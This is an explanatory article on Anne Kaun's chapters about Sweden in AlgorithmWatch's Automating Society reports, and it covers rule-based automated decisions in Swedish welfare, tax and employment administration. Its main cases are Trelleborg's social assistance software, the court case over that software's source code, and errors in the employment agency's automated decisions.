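# Anne Kaun's chapters on Sweden in AlgorithmWatch's Automating Society reports

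## The Automating Society reports, their Sweden chapters and their use in Europe

The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch published two country-by-country surveys of automated decision-making in Europe, both titled *Automating Society*, in January 2019 and October 2020. The media scholar Anne Kaun co-wrote the chapter on Sweden in each, with Julia Velkova in 2019 and Gabriela Taranu in 2020. The chapters deal mainly with software that authorities and companies use to make, or help officials make, decisions about people, such as whether someone receives social assistance or which school a child attends.

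AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit that does research and advocacy. Private foundations and individual donors fund it, according to the Council of Europe's *Blind spots*, a web page for a session on AlgorithmWatch's work. A grant from the Open Society Foundations paid for part of the first edition, *Automating Society* (2019), which AlgorithmWatch produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The two jointly published the second edition, *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), and its imprint lists no outside grant.

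The 2019 edition covered the EU institutions and 12 member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The 2020 edition added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland, for a total of 16 countries. "European" was the accurate term for this larger group, because Switzerland is not an EU member and the United Kingdom had left by then.

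Kaun was an associate professor at Södertörn University in Stockholm when she wrote both chapters. She had studied how activists use media technologies and how prisons have used media, and came to public-sector automation through her work on social media, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's profile of her, *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*. She is now a professor and is building a research hub on digital welfare with a fellowship she has held since 2021. Velkova was a postdoctoral researcher in Helsinki who studied the infrastructure behind digital media, including the waste heat of data centres. Taranu is a marketing specialist with a master's degree in media and communication from Södertörn.

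### What counts as an automated decision

When a resident applied online for a parking permit, a clerk used to read the form, look up the address in the population register, check who owned the car and type the results into a case file. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does such steps by following fixed rules, without learning from data. If the software then proposes a permit and an official has to approve it, that is decision support. If the software issues or refuses the permit and no official takes an active part, that is automated decision-making (ADM), at least as the term is used in Swedish law. An authority can use RPA for either, and the rules can be few. Kaun and Taranu (2020) reported in their chapter *Sweden* that Nacka, a municipality in Stockholm county, had 15 rules for its automated work on adult education.

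AlgorithmWatch used a broader definition in the 2019 edition, covering both ADM and decision support. It included any procedure in which someone delegates all or part of a decision to another person or company, which then uses automatically executed models to act. Under this definition, an ADM "system" includes the model, code and data, as well as the political and economic setting, such as an authority's reasons for buying it. The editors avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they thought it vague and too suggestive of human-like intentions. They also pointed out that simple rule-based software, which most definitions of AI leave out, can still greatly affect people's lives. When they were unsure whether an example fitted the definition, they usually kept it.

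In *Sweden*, Kaun and Velkova used a narrower definition of automated decision-making, taken from Swedish law. Since July 2018 the act on administrative procedure (förvaltningslagen) has allowed state agencies to decide "in an automated manner". According to the commentary on the act, this means that a machine makes the decision without anyone at the authority taking an active part.

The number of ADM systems counted depends on the definition. If software prepares each case and an official signs it, a municipality has an ADM system under AlgorithmWatch's definition but not under the Swedish legal one. The agencies were also unsure what counted as ADM. When Kaun and Taranu asked them about it in late 2019, some mentioned only RPA, while others included the algorithms in social media tools they used for public communication.

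### From a catalogue to a survey of the public sector

Contributors to the 2019 edition had about five days each, which AlgorithmWatch acknowledged was too little time for investigative work or freedom of information requests. As a result, the Swedish chapter mostly catalogues information that was already public.

Kaun and Velkova first covered the government's 2018 national AI strategy, its committee to speed up policy on matters such as connected vehicles and precision medicine, and a 1,314-page official report on the law for self-driving vehicles. They observed that the strategy gave priority to engineers, and they questioned how far other groups in society were involved. They then reported that the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) had concluded that work had grown more standardised and repetitive over 20 years, although it also found workplaces where automation had raised skills.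 Unionen, a white-collar union, was polling its members about jobs lost to automation. A private research programme financed by the Wallenberg foundations had granted €100 million to two universities for machine learning and related mathematics.

The chapter ends with six entries on systems in use. Five cover private companies' products: software that assesses airline compensation claims, credit scoring, self-driving lorries, an app for home insurance claims, and an eye-tracking test for dyslexia that its maker sells to schools and municipalities. Some of these, such as the lorries, have little to do with decisions about people. The sixth entry, on Trelleborg's system for deciding applications for social assistance, is the only one in which a public authority used software to decide what a citizen was entitled to.

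Kaun and Velkova opened the chapter with its two broadest claims and gave no reference for either. They wrote that regulation lagged behind the spread of ADM in public services and that the public was largely unaware of it.

The rest of the chapter supports the claim that regulation was "lagging" for municipalities, but the claim is debatable for state agencies. The 2018 clause did not cover municipalities, whose rules, as Kaun and Velkova read them, still required a person to approve each decision and take responsibility for it. Trelleborg had been issuing decisions automatically since 2017, so practice there was ahead of the law. Parliament had just given state agencies permission to automate decisions, but it was uncertain whether that permission was compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.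 Kaun and Velkova reported, without testing it, the official answer that the Swedish act contained enough protection, including a right to appeal.

For the claim about awareness the chapter offers much less, only the observation that Trelleborg had not explicitly informed its applicants about the automation.

The 2020 chapter is based on stronger evidence. Kaun and Taranu sent information requests to 321 government agencies and supporting units, and interviewed someone about automation at the Public Employment Service. Most of their cases come from public administration, but they also include a few unusual ones, such as a sensor wristband for elderly care and microchip implants, which roughly 5,000 Swedes have and which can open doors and work photocopiers.

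Face recognition, which the 2019 chapter did not cover, now took up a good deal of space. The Swedish police had run pilot projects on crime scene pictures and CCTV footage without informing the Data Protection Authority. In 2019, the authority had approved matching faces against a register of offenders. An application to test the technology at Skavsta airport failed the same year, and the government submitted a revised one in 2020. The authority was also reviewing police use of Clearview, an American face recognition app.

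Kaun and Taranu also drew on surveys by others. In 2019 the Nordic Council of Ministers looked at two municipalities in each of the five Nordic countries and found many pilots, often of chatbots, but no broad use of AI or ADM. The Swedish Agency for Digital Government, founded in 2018 to coordinate digitalisation, wanted more AI in public administration. In spring 2020 it proposed a centre of expertise, a guide for authorities and a legal basis for trials, and named data security and ethics as the main difficulties.

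Kaun and Taranu found few cases of fully automated decision-making in Sweden. RPA was the dominant form of automation, on platforms from companies such as UiPath and Blue Prism, and authorities often ran their projects with consulting firms such as PricewaterhouseCoopers. Public bodies were experimenting in legally grey areas. Kaun and Taranu were less concerned about the number of systems than about the private companies behind them, which were becoming responsible for parts of critical social infrastructure.

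This does not fit well with the introduction to the same edition, where AlgorithmWatch wrote that the use of ADM had "vastly increased in just over a year". The Swedish material cannot confirm that increase, because nobody had counted systems for the 2019 chapter and so there was no baseline. Only 15 of the 213 bodies that answered in 2019 said they relied on ADM.

A reviewer raised a similar difficulty with *The Data Welfare State* (2025), in which Kaun and the Estonian sociologist Anu Masso describe a form of welfare state built on data and automation. In *Book review*, Assem Hemmat (2025) objected that much of the evidence comes from pilots that were often never fully implemented, so the data welfare state is not yet fully in operation. Hemmat also thought that the book conflates automation, digitalisation and data collection. This criticism is about the book, but anyone who counts the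 Swedish cases in the two chapters faces the same problem.

### Public awareness and the three-country survey

Kaun later studied public opinion directly, with Masso and the Norway-based communication scholar Anders Olof Larsson. The fieldwork for their survey ran from 18 October to 9 November 2021, though the survey is usually dated 2023, when they published the first article from it. The research company Kantar Sifo used online panels to survey 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, all aged 18 to 75. The Swedish questionnaire had gone to 6,083 people, so about 16 per cent answered. In *Automation scenarios*, a second article from the same data, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) conceded that such rates are not high but called them typical of online panels.

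The researchers showed respondents three statements about their rights when they provide data for ADM and asked them to rate their awareness of each right from 1 (not aware) to 3 (very aware). In a Södertörn University press release on the news service idw, Kaun summarized the result by saying that people are generally not aware of these rights.

This is close to the 2019 claim but not the same. A person can know that their municipality automates decisions without knowing what rights apply to the data, and answers from 2021 cannot show what Swedes knew in 2018. A 2022 article by Denk, Hedström and Karlsson provides better support. Kaun and her co-authors cite it for the statement that only a minority of citizens are aware of ADM in the public sector. The 2019 claim was therefore probably right, although Kaun and Velkova had not shown it.

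How Swedes compare with Estonians and Germans is less clear, because summaries of the 2023 article differ. According to the press release, Estonians and Swedes are more positive about automation than Germans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that trust and awareness are highest in Germany and perceived risk is highest in Sweden. Both summaries could be correct if "positive" refers to something other than trust, such as how suitable people think ADM is for particular tasks, which the survey measured separately.

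The 2024 article gives figures for three invented scenarios. In the first, an employment service groups job seekers by their scores on a 20-item questionnaire. In the second, social services calculate a child's risk of harm at home. In the third, police use face recognition to pick out people to stop and search, with a fairly high rate of false matches. The table shows the mean response on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers more favourable.

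| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Risk scores in child welfare | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Face recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Each country ranks first once, and the gaps are small. Sweden's lead over Estonia on child welfare was not statistically significant, nor was its difference from Germany on policing. These numbers are too weak to support much of a theory of national character.

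Kaun told the Wallenberg foundation that citizens are more critical of police work and surveillance than of other uses, yet the Swedish mean for sorting job seekers was lower than the one for face recognition. The comparison is rough, since respondents judged different statements in each scenario. The press release gave varying trust in authorities as one possible reason for the differences between countries. Within the countries, Kaun, Larsson and Masso found that people with more trust in public institutions tended to be less favourable to the scenarios, although for Swedes the link was not significant in the job-seeker scenario.

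### The reports in European debate

AlgorithmWatch presented the first edition at the European Parliament in Brussels on 29 January 2019. The event was hosted by members of parliament Liisa Jaakonsaari (Socialists and Democrats), Julia Reda (Greens/European Free Alliance) and Michał Boni (the centre-right European People's Party), according to AlgorithmWatch's launch announcement, *Automating Society 2019* (2019). Members commented on the results and a panel of experts discussed them. AlgorithmWatch also presented the report at Privacy Camp and the CPDP conference.

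All of this concerned the report as a whole. The announcement gives examples from Finland, Italy, Poland, Denmark and the Netherlands, and mentions Sweden only in the list of countries. The same is true of the page of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which reproduces much of AlgorithmWatch's text. The speakers at that session were Matthias Spielkamp, the director of AlgorithmWatch, and Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki. The launch and the conference session gave people in these institutions the chance to hear about the report, but they do not show whether any EU, UN or Council of Europe document cites the Swedish chapters.

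The clearest use of the Swedish research is in the 2020 edition itself. Its introduction describes the media and civil society as a driving force for accountability, and the first example is the journalists who forced the release of the code behind Trelleborg's system. The policy recommendations mention Spain, France, Belgium and Germany, but not Sweden.

Those recommendations were more concrete than the ones from 2019, when AlgorithmWatch had asked in general terms for more expertise in public administration, capable oversight bodies, and regulation that goes beyond data protection. In 2020 it wanted EU legislation to oblige every member state to keep a public register of the ADM systems in its public sector. Authorities would have to disclose each system's purpose, the logic of its model and its developer. Researchers, journalists and civil society organisations would get a legal right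 of access to data. AlgorithmWatch also called for auditing methods, independent national centres of expertise without regulatory powers, and a ban until further notice on public face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a requirement similar to the register. Public authorities that use a high-risk AI system must register that use in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. High-risk systems include those that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. This similarity is not evidence that the recommendations influenced the Act. The president of the European Commission had already promised AI legislation in 2019, and the Commission had published its white paper in February 2020, eight months before the recommendations appeared.

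The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare benefits. Which rules bind a Swedish authority in late 2026 therefore depends on the amended text rather than the original date.

AlgorithmWatch asked for a register of all automated decision-making in the public sector, whatever the technique, but the Act applies to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Much of what Kaun and Taranu found in Sweden was robotic process automation, which works that way. A municipality could therefore use fixed rules to decide on social assistance, with no official involved, and probably have nothing to register under the Act.

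## Trelleborg's automated decisions on social assistance

In 2017 Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people in the far south of Sweden, became the first in the country to let software decide on social assistance. Social assistance is the means-tested, last-resort support that municipalities pay to people who cannot cover rent, food and other basic costs. The software is a form of robotic process automation (RPA). Staff called it Ernst at first, and drew a picture of it together in a workshop. The "Trelleborg model", as other municipalities know it, also includes online applications and a reorganisation that moves social assistance from the social services to the department responsible for work.

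### A monthly reapplication

First-time applicants meet a caseworker. They then have to reapply every month, and only these reapplications can go to the software. AlgorithmWatch described the steps in *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, a story from early 2020.

The applicant enters income and expenses in an online form. The software compares them with the previous month's figures and fetches tax and income statements and student loan data from a database that combines records from seven agencies. It then applies its rules to reach a yes or a no. If little has changed, it issues the decision in less than a minute, where applicants could previously wait two days. A person with the same rent and part-time wage as last month could therefore get a decision that no official had looked at. If the applicant's situation has changed significantly,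 the software forwards the application to a caseworker instead. This would probably happen to someone who had just separated from a partner.

In early 2020 the software processed about one in three reapplications from start to finish. Caseworkers handled the rest, which involved circumstances the software could not deal with. In the 2019 chapter, Kaun and Velkova wrote that the system automatically checked "new applications" and then issued a decision. Most readers would take this to mean first-time applications, but first-time applicants always met a caseworker.

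### Fewer caseworkers and fewer recipients

Kaun and Velkova also reported that the number of caseworkers had fallen from 11 to 3, and that the municipality said it had considerably reduced the number of people on social assistance. Neither change can be attributed to the software alone.

The number of people processing applications fell from 11 to 3, a reduction of almost three quarters, but the software decided only a third of the reapplications and none of the first applications. Part of the explanation is that Trelleborg moved staff from paperwork to meeting recipients in person, so the figure does not measure jobs lost. Online applications also mattered. Trelleborg reports on the OECD page *New ways of providing social support through process automation* that 75 per cent of applications came in online in 2016 and that every applicant got a decision within one working day. Decisions had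 previously taken ten days. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to have come before the software began to issue decisions in 2017.

In 2017, 450 people moved off social assistance, compared with about 168 five years earlier. The municipality attributed this to a broader programme for getting the long-term unemployed into work. The number who leave also depends on how many people were receiving assistance and how easy it was to find a job that year. Without a comparison with similar municipalities, it is impossible to say how much the programme contributed, let alone the software.

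### Kungsbacka, Nacka and the spread of the model

The innovation agency Vinnova and the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions (SKR) backed a programme to help 14 other municipalities adopt Trelleborg's way of working. The programme went less well than the prizes and publicity suggested. In *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), the social work researcher Lupita Svensson (2019) reports that only nine of the 14 completed it and only a couple automated anything while it ran.

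Kungsbacka, on the west coast, became known for resistance to the Trelleborg model. When the municipality introduced the model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Fewer than half of them later came back. A local union representative told AlgorithmWatch that the social workers thought the automated part might be illegal and that the reorganisation would make it harder to see the whole of a family's situation, including how the children were doing. Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation in early 2020, so the social workers left before any software had decided a case there.

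Nacka also took Trelleborg as its example, but any unit in the municipality could apply to run a pilot, with help from a central team. Kaun and Taranu reported that Nacka's software, Yasmine, used 200 rules for social assistance, compared with 15 for adult education. The difference suggests that a caseworker has to consider many more circumstances when someone applies for social assistance.

Svensson surveyed all 290 municipalities in 2019. She found that 86 took applications for social assistance online and that 16 of these used RPA to process them. Six of the 16 had used it for less than six months, and two of those were just starting to use it when her report went to press. Only Trelleborg let the software make the decision, while the others used it for decision support. Svensson had trouble finding enough experienced municipalities to interview. She considered this a finding in itself,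 because people in the field, the media and the union that had commissioned her all believed that automation was much more common.

Growth since then has been slow. In SKR's November 2019 survey, 8 per cent of municipalities used some form of automation for social assistance and 40 per cent planned to automate administrative work within a few years. By 2024 about 10 per cent used RPA, according to *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024). The two figures for use may have been counted slightly differently, but many of the plans clearly came to nothing or were delayed.

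### Effects on decisions, caseworkers and applicants

Stranz and colleagues also tested most directly whether automation changes what applicants get. They collected 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before RPA was introduced and half from after. Assessments were far less generous afterwards. The change was greatest for requests outside the national standard, which sets amounts for everyday costs such as food and clothing.

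However, they found no significant relation between RPA use and whether applicants were judged eligible. Other things may have changed over the same period, such as local guidelines or the mix of applicants. All four municipalities had adopted RPA, so there was no comparison group without it. The result is a good reason to look more closely at requests outside the standard, but it does not show that the software made social assistance stricter.

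Svensson's interviews give a better idea of the daily work. She and a colleague did 26 of them with politicians, managers, project leaders and caseworkers in ten municipalities. Caseworkers in a few places said that they handled twice as many cases as before and that applicants got their decisions much sooner.

They also described two kinds of error. If the software could not read what an applicant had entered, it stopped and a caseworker had to ask for more information. If the applicant entered a wrong but plausible figure, the software calculated the wrong amount, and staff would notice only if they happened to spot-check that case. Several caseworkers did not trust this arrangement and kept asking for receipts and bank statements, which used up some of the time the software was supposed to save them.

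Municipalities differed in how they used the rest of the time. In those that had come furthest, caseworkers said they could now talk with clients about things other than money. Others said the job had become more bureaucratic, with fewer meetings, and in some cases managers had left vacant posts unfilled. Managers and staff in two smaller municipalities gave a similar account in 17 interviews in 2021. They had used the time to handle more applications or to see clients more, but did not think the quality of the service had improved. Slides from Lund University (2023) likewise list both more frequent meetings with clients and new administrative tasks.

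Not all of the standardisation came from the software. Svensson argued that RPA suited social assistance because the work had become so rule-bound over the previous 25 years that caseworkers were already doing a kind of manual automation. Developers usually built the software by watching and recording caseworkers at work. Svensson told AlgorithmWatch that this risked copying existing norms and values into a system that municipalities then regarded as impartial.

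Much less is known about the applicants. Svensson had no time to interview any, but she found that only one municipality clearly told applicants that it used automation. Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino (2025), in *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled*, included clients among their 28 interviews in two social assistance organisations. The title lists the three roles they saw clients take on when dealing with staff. An online system works best for people who can manage the form, report their finances correctly and do without regular contact, but people who need last-resort support cannot always do these things.

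### Who was allowed to decide

The 2018 rule that let state agencies automate decisions, such as those on parental benefit, did not cover municipalities, where committees of elected politicians decide on matters such as social assistance. The committees could delegate these decisions to an employee, but the law had no provision for delegating them to software. Most authorities took this to mean that automated decisions were illegal in municipalities.

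Trelleborg and its lawyers disagreed. The project leader told Kaun in October 2018 that every case had a formally accountable official. An official also judged whether the applicant was available for work, which she called the main question in the process. In that sense, she said, "we do not have fully automated decisions". Gothenburg later used a similar "decision support" defence for its school placements.

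This argument is more convincing about who is responsible than about who makes the decision. An official had assessed the applicant at some point, and someone could be held responsible if things went wrong. But in a third of reapplications, no official looked at that month's figures before the decision went out. Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, argued in a newspaper article in January 2020 that the municipality's own delegation rules did not cover the software and that the "robot" was therefore acting illegally.

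Parliament closed the legal gap two years later by allowing municipalities and regions to delegate decisions to an "automated decision function". The government's bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), requires that the Administrative Procedure Act apply in full to the case and that no other law prevent the delegation. The amending act, *SFS 2022:638* (2022), took effect on 1 July 2022 and excludes procurement and decisions that cannot be appealed, among other things. The change made Trelleborg's practice possible in principle, but it did not settle whether the municipality had broken the law in the previous five years.

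The reform also left municipalities to work out which cases are suitable for automated decisions. In *Yttrande över betänkandet En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*, the Parliamentary Ombudsman Per Lennerbrant (2021) supported the reform but thought the guidance sparse. The inquiry behind it had given only two examples of suitable cases, without explaining why it chose them. Both came from a request by SKR, which had also listed social assistance, and Lennerbrant wanted a fuller discussion of SKR's examples.

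In Enström's motion *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125*, members of the opposition Moderate Party asked for the elected municipal council to take any decision to delegate, and for openness about the automated function. The parliamentary committee backed the government's version. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022), Sundsvall, one of the first to use the new law, wrote a checklist for judging whether a decision can and should be automated, and interviewed pupils who apply for bus passes. Bus passes are a much easier case to automate than social assistance.

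A further objection concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires national laws authorising fully automated decisions to contain suitable safeguards. In *Remissyttrande*, the response of Lund University's law faculty, Persson, Wenander and Carlin (2021) supported the reform but pointed out that legal scholars had questioned the government's view that the Administrative Procedure Act is enough. They suggested additional rules, especially to make the process transparent. If the objection is correct, it also applies to state agencies, which rely on the same guarantees.

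### The source code

Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, was one of two people who tried to find out how Trelleborg's software reached its decisions. He asked for the source code under the principle of public access, the constitutional right to see official records. The municipality refused, arguing first that the code was not an official document and then that it was a trade secret. On 21 February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled in Ramel's favour. The municipality owned the software, which a Danish company had written for it, so there was no product on sale to protect. The court also considered that releasing the code to Ramel would not harm any individual.

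Other journalists then asked for a copy. Trelleborg passed the request to the Danish company, which sent the code without anyone checking it first. The code contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people who seemed to have been in contact with the municipality about welfare. The data had apparently been in the code, where subcontractors could also see it, since 2017. Kaun and Taranu wrote that the request came from the financial newspaper *Dagens Industri*. This seems to be a mistake, because the data journalists who investigated the code say in Journalism++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020) that they worked for AlgorithmWatch and the weekly *Dagens Samhälle*.

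The code was of limited use. It ran to 136,000 lines in 127 files, some of which seemed to hold rules no longer in use, and it depended on other programs. The journalists could begin to outline a decision tree with a lot of work, but they could not be certain what the rules did without the data that the software used. The ruling established that a municipality may have to release code that it owns, but it did not give the public a right to an explanation of that code.

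### Vinge's request for "meaningful information"

In June 2018, Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its software made decisions. The municipality showed him a short film. He complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen in September 2019, and then received some screenshots and a flow chart. Vinge said he still did not know which factors led to a refusal, while Trelleborg maintained that it had supplied everything he had asked for. The complaint was still pending in autumn 2020.

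His union, Akademikerförbundet SSR, has since developed a political programme from the dispute. In *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* ("Your colleague has become an algorithm", 2023), it calls for explanations that people can understand without knowing how to program, a human responsible for each decision, and an ombudsman for algorithms. The union also criticised the 2022 reform for having too few rules on how municipalities should automate.

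The phrase "meaningful information" comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to learn about the logic behind automated decisions that affect them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what this requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

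By this standard, 136,000 lines of code would not count as an explanation, and a general flow chart probably wouldn't either. Vinge asked which factors lead to a refusal, which is close to what the court had in mind. But he was asking as a union economist, and Article 15 gives the right to the person whose data the authority has used. An applicant refused by the software would have a much better claim, unless Trelleborg could persuade a court that an official had made the decision.

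## Employment, social insurance and tax: automation in state agencies

State agencies had been using software to make decisions for decades when Trelleborg began doing so. Two studies measured how common this was in 2019. Kaun and Taranu counted agencies while the National Audit Office counted decisions, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Fifteen agencies and 121 million decisions

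In November 2019, Kaun and Taranu asked 321 government agencies and supporting units whether they worked with ADM, and in which areas. The request, as worded in Kaun's conference slides, *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (2020), covered "all automated decisions with direct effects for a person" that used data about that person, "including Robotic Process Automation". By the end of the month 213 bodies had replied and 84 had not, and the researchers could not reach the other 24. Fifteen of those that replied (7 per cent) said they used ADM.

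Several respondents wrote back to ask what ADM meant, and the wording of the question may have added to the confusion. An agency that used RPA only to prepare cases could have answered yes because of the RPA, or no because officials made its decisions. The figure of 15 may therefore include some decision support and miss some ADM. It also leaves out the bodies that did not reply, a third of those asked.

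The National Audit Office found almost the same number using a different method. No list of agencies with ADM existed, so the auditors went through annual reports, websites and budget documents from about 70 agencies that handle many cases. They then asked 20 of these agencies whether they made automated decisions about people or companies. Fourteen said they did, and 13 filled in a questionnaire. The office published the results in November 2020 in *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, with an English summary, *Automated decision-making in public administration*.

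The 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019. Of these, 137 million (93 per cent) went through processes that allow automated decisions, and software made 121 million (82 per cent) with no official involved. That is about 12 per person in Sweden, although some of the decisions concerned companies. The agencies estimated these totals because they do not normally compile such figures.

The automated decisions came from 112 processes. The Transport Agency automated four of them in the 1970s. Agencies automated nine more by the end of the 1990s and another 97 between 2000 and 2019. The Tax Agency gave no date for the remaining two. The oldest processes generally produce the most decisions. The software followed fixed conditions, and none of the agencies used AI to make a decision.

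The two studies are compatible because just three agencies, for social insurance, tax and transport, made 80 per cent of the automated decisions. A count of agencies gives the Tax Agency the same weight as a body with a single small automated process.

The auditors' analysis has a similar problem. They put the average level of automation in the 112 processes at 69 per cent and concluded that officials decide almost a third of cases. But by their own totals, officials decided 16 million of 137 million cases, or 12 per cent. The average apparently gives a small process the same weight as a large one.

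Kaun and Taranu concluded that there were "not too many instances of fully automated decision-making". This fairly describes organisations, especially municipalities, where Trelleborg was the only known case for social assistance. Many people in Sweden nevertheless receive automated decisions. The audit appeared just after the chapter, so Kaun and Taranu could not use its figures, but they knew it was coming and had named the pensions, social insurance and tax agencies as the furthest ahead with automation.

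The auditors cite a 2019 study by Denk, Hedström and Karlsson, in which only 20 per cent of citizens knew that the public sector used ADM. Seven of the 13 agencies told people that they used it. Some of the other six pointed out that no law required them to, and one reason they gave was that the way an agency decides should not affect how valid people think the decision is.

### The Public Employment Service

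Kaun and Taranu looked most closely at the Public Employment Service, which was experimenting with automation. They reported that budget cuts of about SEK 2.9 billion in 2019 led the agency to lay off 1,700 people and close offices, mainly outside the big cities. The agency had already planned to automate more, but now it needed to do so faster and with less money.

In early 2019, AlgorithmWatch's Tom Wills had instead reported a budget cut of SEK 800 million and up to 4,500 layoffs among 13,500 employees. The agency had announced 4,500 as the maximum, so a lower final number is plausible. The two budget figures are harder to reconcile, unless they refer to different parts of the budget.

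The agency used automation in three areas. Job seekers registered themselves online and then had a telephone or video call within a month. People in training or other programmes reported every month on their efforts to find work, and software registered and evaluated the reports and decided whether support would continue. Software also checked the finances of companies that applied for subsidies to hire the long-term unemployed. It marked companies green if they were eligible, yellow if someone had to check them manually, and red if they were not eligible.

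An interviewee told Kaun and Taranu that caseworkers had limited ability to challenge these ratings. This is only one person's account, but it affects how to classify the system, because if a caseworker cannot overturn a red rating, the refusal the company receives is automated even if a person signs it.

The software for activity reports issued warnings or withheld payments when people did not meet their obligations. Officials began to examine it after it failed to produce letters they were expecting, and their 2018 review found that 10 to 15 per cent of its decisions were probably incorrect. The agency switched the software off that autumn and returned the work to staff, but it did not tell the public. The public broadcaster SVT revealed the problem in early 2019.

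According to the agency, the system had made 500,000 decisions on warnings or sanctions, so 50,000 to 75,000 were probably wrong. AlgorithmWatch's headline referred to "up to 70,000 unemployed". If that figure comes from the same estimate, it counts a person with two wrong warnings twice and includes people who received a warning but lost no money. The agency blamed problems with its website and with registering paper reports, among other things. It promised to correct the case of anyone wrongly affected who got in touch.

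Kaun and Velkova wrote about the failure in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* at the time, but the 2020 chapter does not mention it and describes the handling of activity reports as automated. The agency later developed a version that selects reports by risk. Job seekers submitted about 354,000 reports a month in 2021, and the agency has to review each within 14 days, according to WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022). At five minutes each, reviewing them all by hand would take 29,500 hours a month, or the work of roughly 180 full-time employees, which helps explain why the agency tried again. The announcement gives no error rate to compare with the earlier 10 to 15 per cent.

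Software has also caused problems when officials make the decisions. A caseworker who removes someone from the register of job seekers must choose one of eight preset reasons in the system and can only add text to it. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings* (2025), the Parliamentary Ombudsmen called this unacceptable because the explanation may be misleading or wrong. They criticised the agency for similar shortcomings in three other cases and noted that they had repeatedly pointed out such faults.

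In another case, the agency had sent its reasons as a separate document because the system limited the number of characters in an automatically generated decision. The agency told the Ombudsmen that such a system was not acceptable. An inspection in May 2025 then found that several types of decision existed in two versions, one for the person concerned and one for internal use. The Ombudsmen responded with "very serious criticism" in *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt*. Someone who wants to appeal needs to know the actual reason for the decision.

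The agency also has an algorithm that recommends labour market programmes for job seekers based on their predicted risk of unemployment. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) points out that the people at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme would help most. Even perfect predictions could therefore lead to a poor allocation, which is an argument for letting caseworkers depart from the recommendation.

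### Tax and parental benefit

The auditors studied three processes in detail: annual income tax, learner's permits for drivers, and parental benefit, which the Social Insurance Agency pays to parents who stay at home with a child.

| Process | Automated since | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | probably the 1980s | 6.7 million | 90% |
| Parental benefit | 2014 | 3.3 million | 56% |
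| Learner's permits | 2010 | 353,000 | 56% |

The tax percentage also covers sole traders. The detailed findings cover only these processes, which together account for about 8 million of the 121 million automated decisions.

All three work in much the same way. When a parent applies for parental benefit, the software checks whether they have Swedish social insurance, what they earn, whether they are entitled to benefit for that child and whether they already receive another benefit for the same days. If everything is in order, the software grants the application. Otherwise it passes the case to a caseworker, who can either decide it or fix the problem and send it back to the software. The software never refuses parental benefit, even in part, so its mistakes are more likely to be wrongful payments than refusals like those the unemployed experienced.

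The share of parents who got a decision within 30 days rose from 88 per cent in 2013, the year before automation, to 94 per cent in 2014. It was still 94 per cent in 2018–2019, although the share of fully automated decisions had doubled from 28 to 56 per cent. Other things changed too, such as the share of online applications, which rose from 89 to 99 per cent between 2013 and 2019.

In 2019, 70 per cent of taxpayers had their final assessment from the Tax Agency by June, compared with 39 per cent in 2010. This was partly because the agency had moved its first decision date from June to April. Digital returns also helped, because paper returns contained, by the agency's estimate, five times as many errors such as wrong sums. Correcting such errors and dealing with additional information from taxpayers still took the equivalent of 340 full-time employees in 2019.

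Administrative costs fell in all three processes, but the auditors could establish that automation was the cause only for parental benefit. They also found that automation had made treatment more equal in some respects, because every case goes through the same automatic checks and the same criteria determine which cases an official sees. However, officials did not always treat similar cases alike.

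The auditors were more critical of how the agencies checked their results. The agencies tested that their systems worked, but seldom followed up whether fully automated decisions had been correct, and did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error. Twelve of the 13 agencies in the wider survey had discovered errors in their automated processes. They had learned of wrong decisions from members of the public or caseworkers as often as through their own follow-up, according to parliament's constitution committee in *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021). The three agencies studied in detail reported no programming errors in those processes, but this is only partly reassuring because they had done little to look for wrong decisions.

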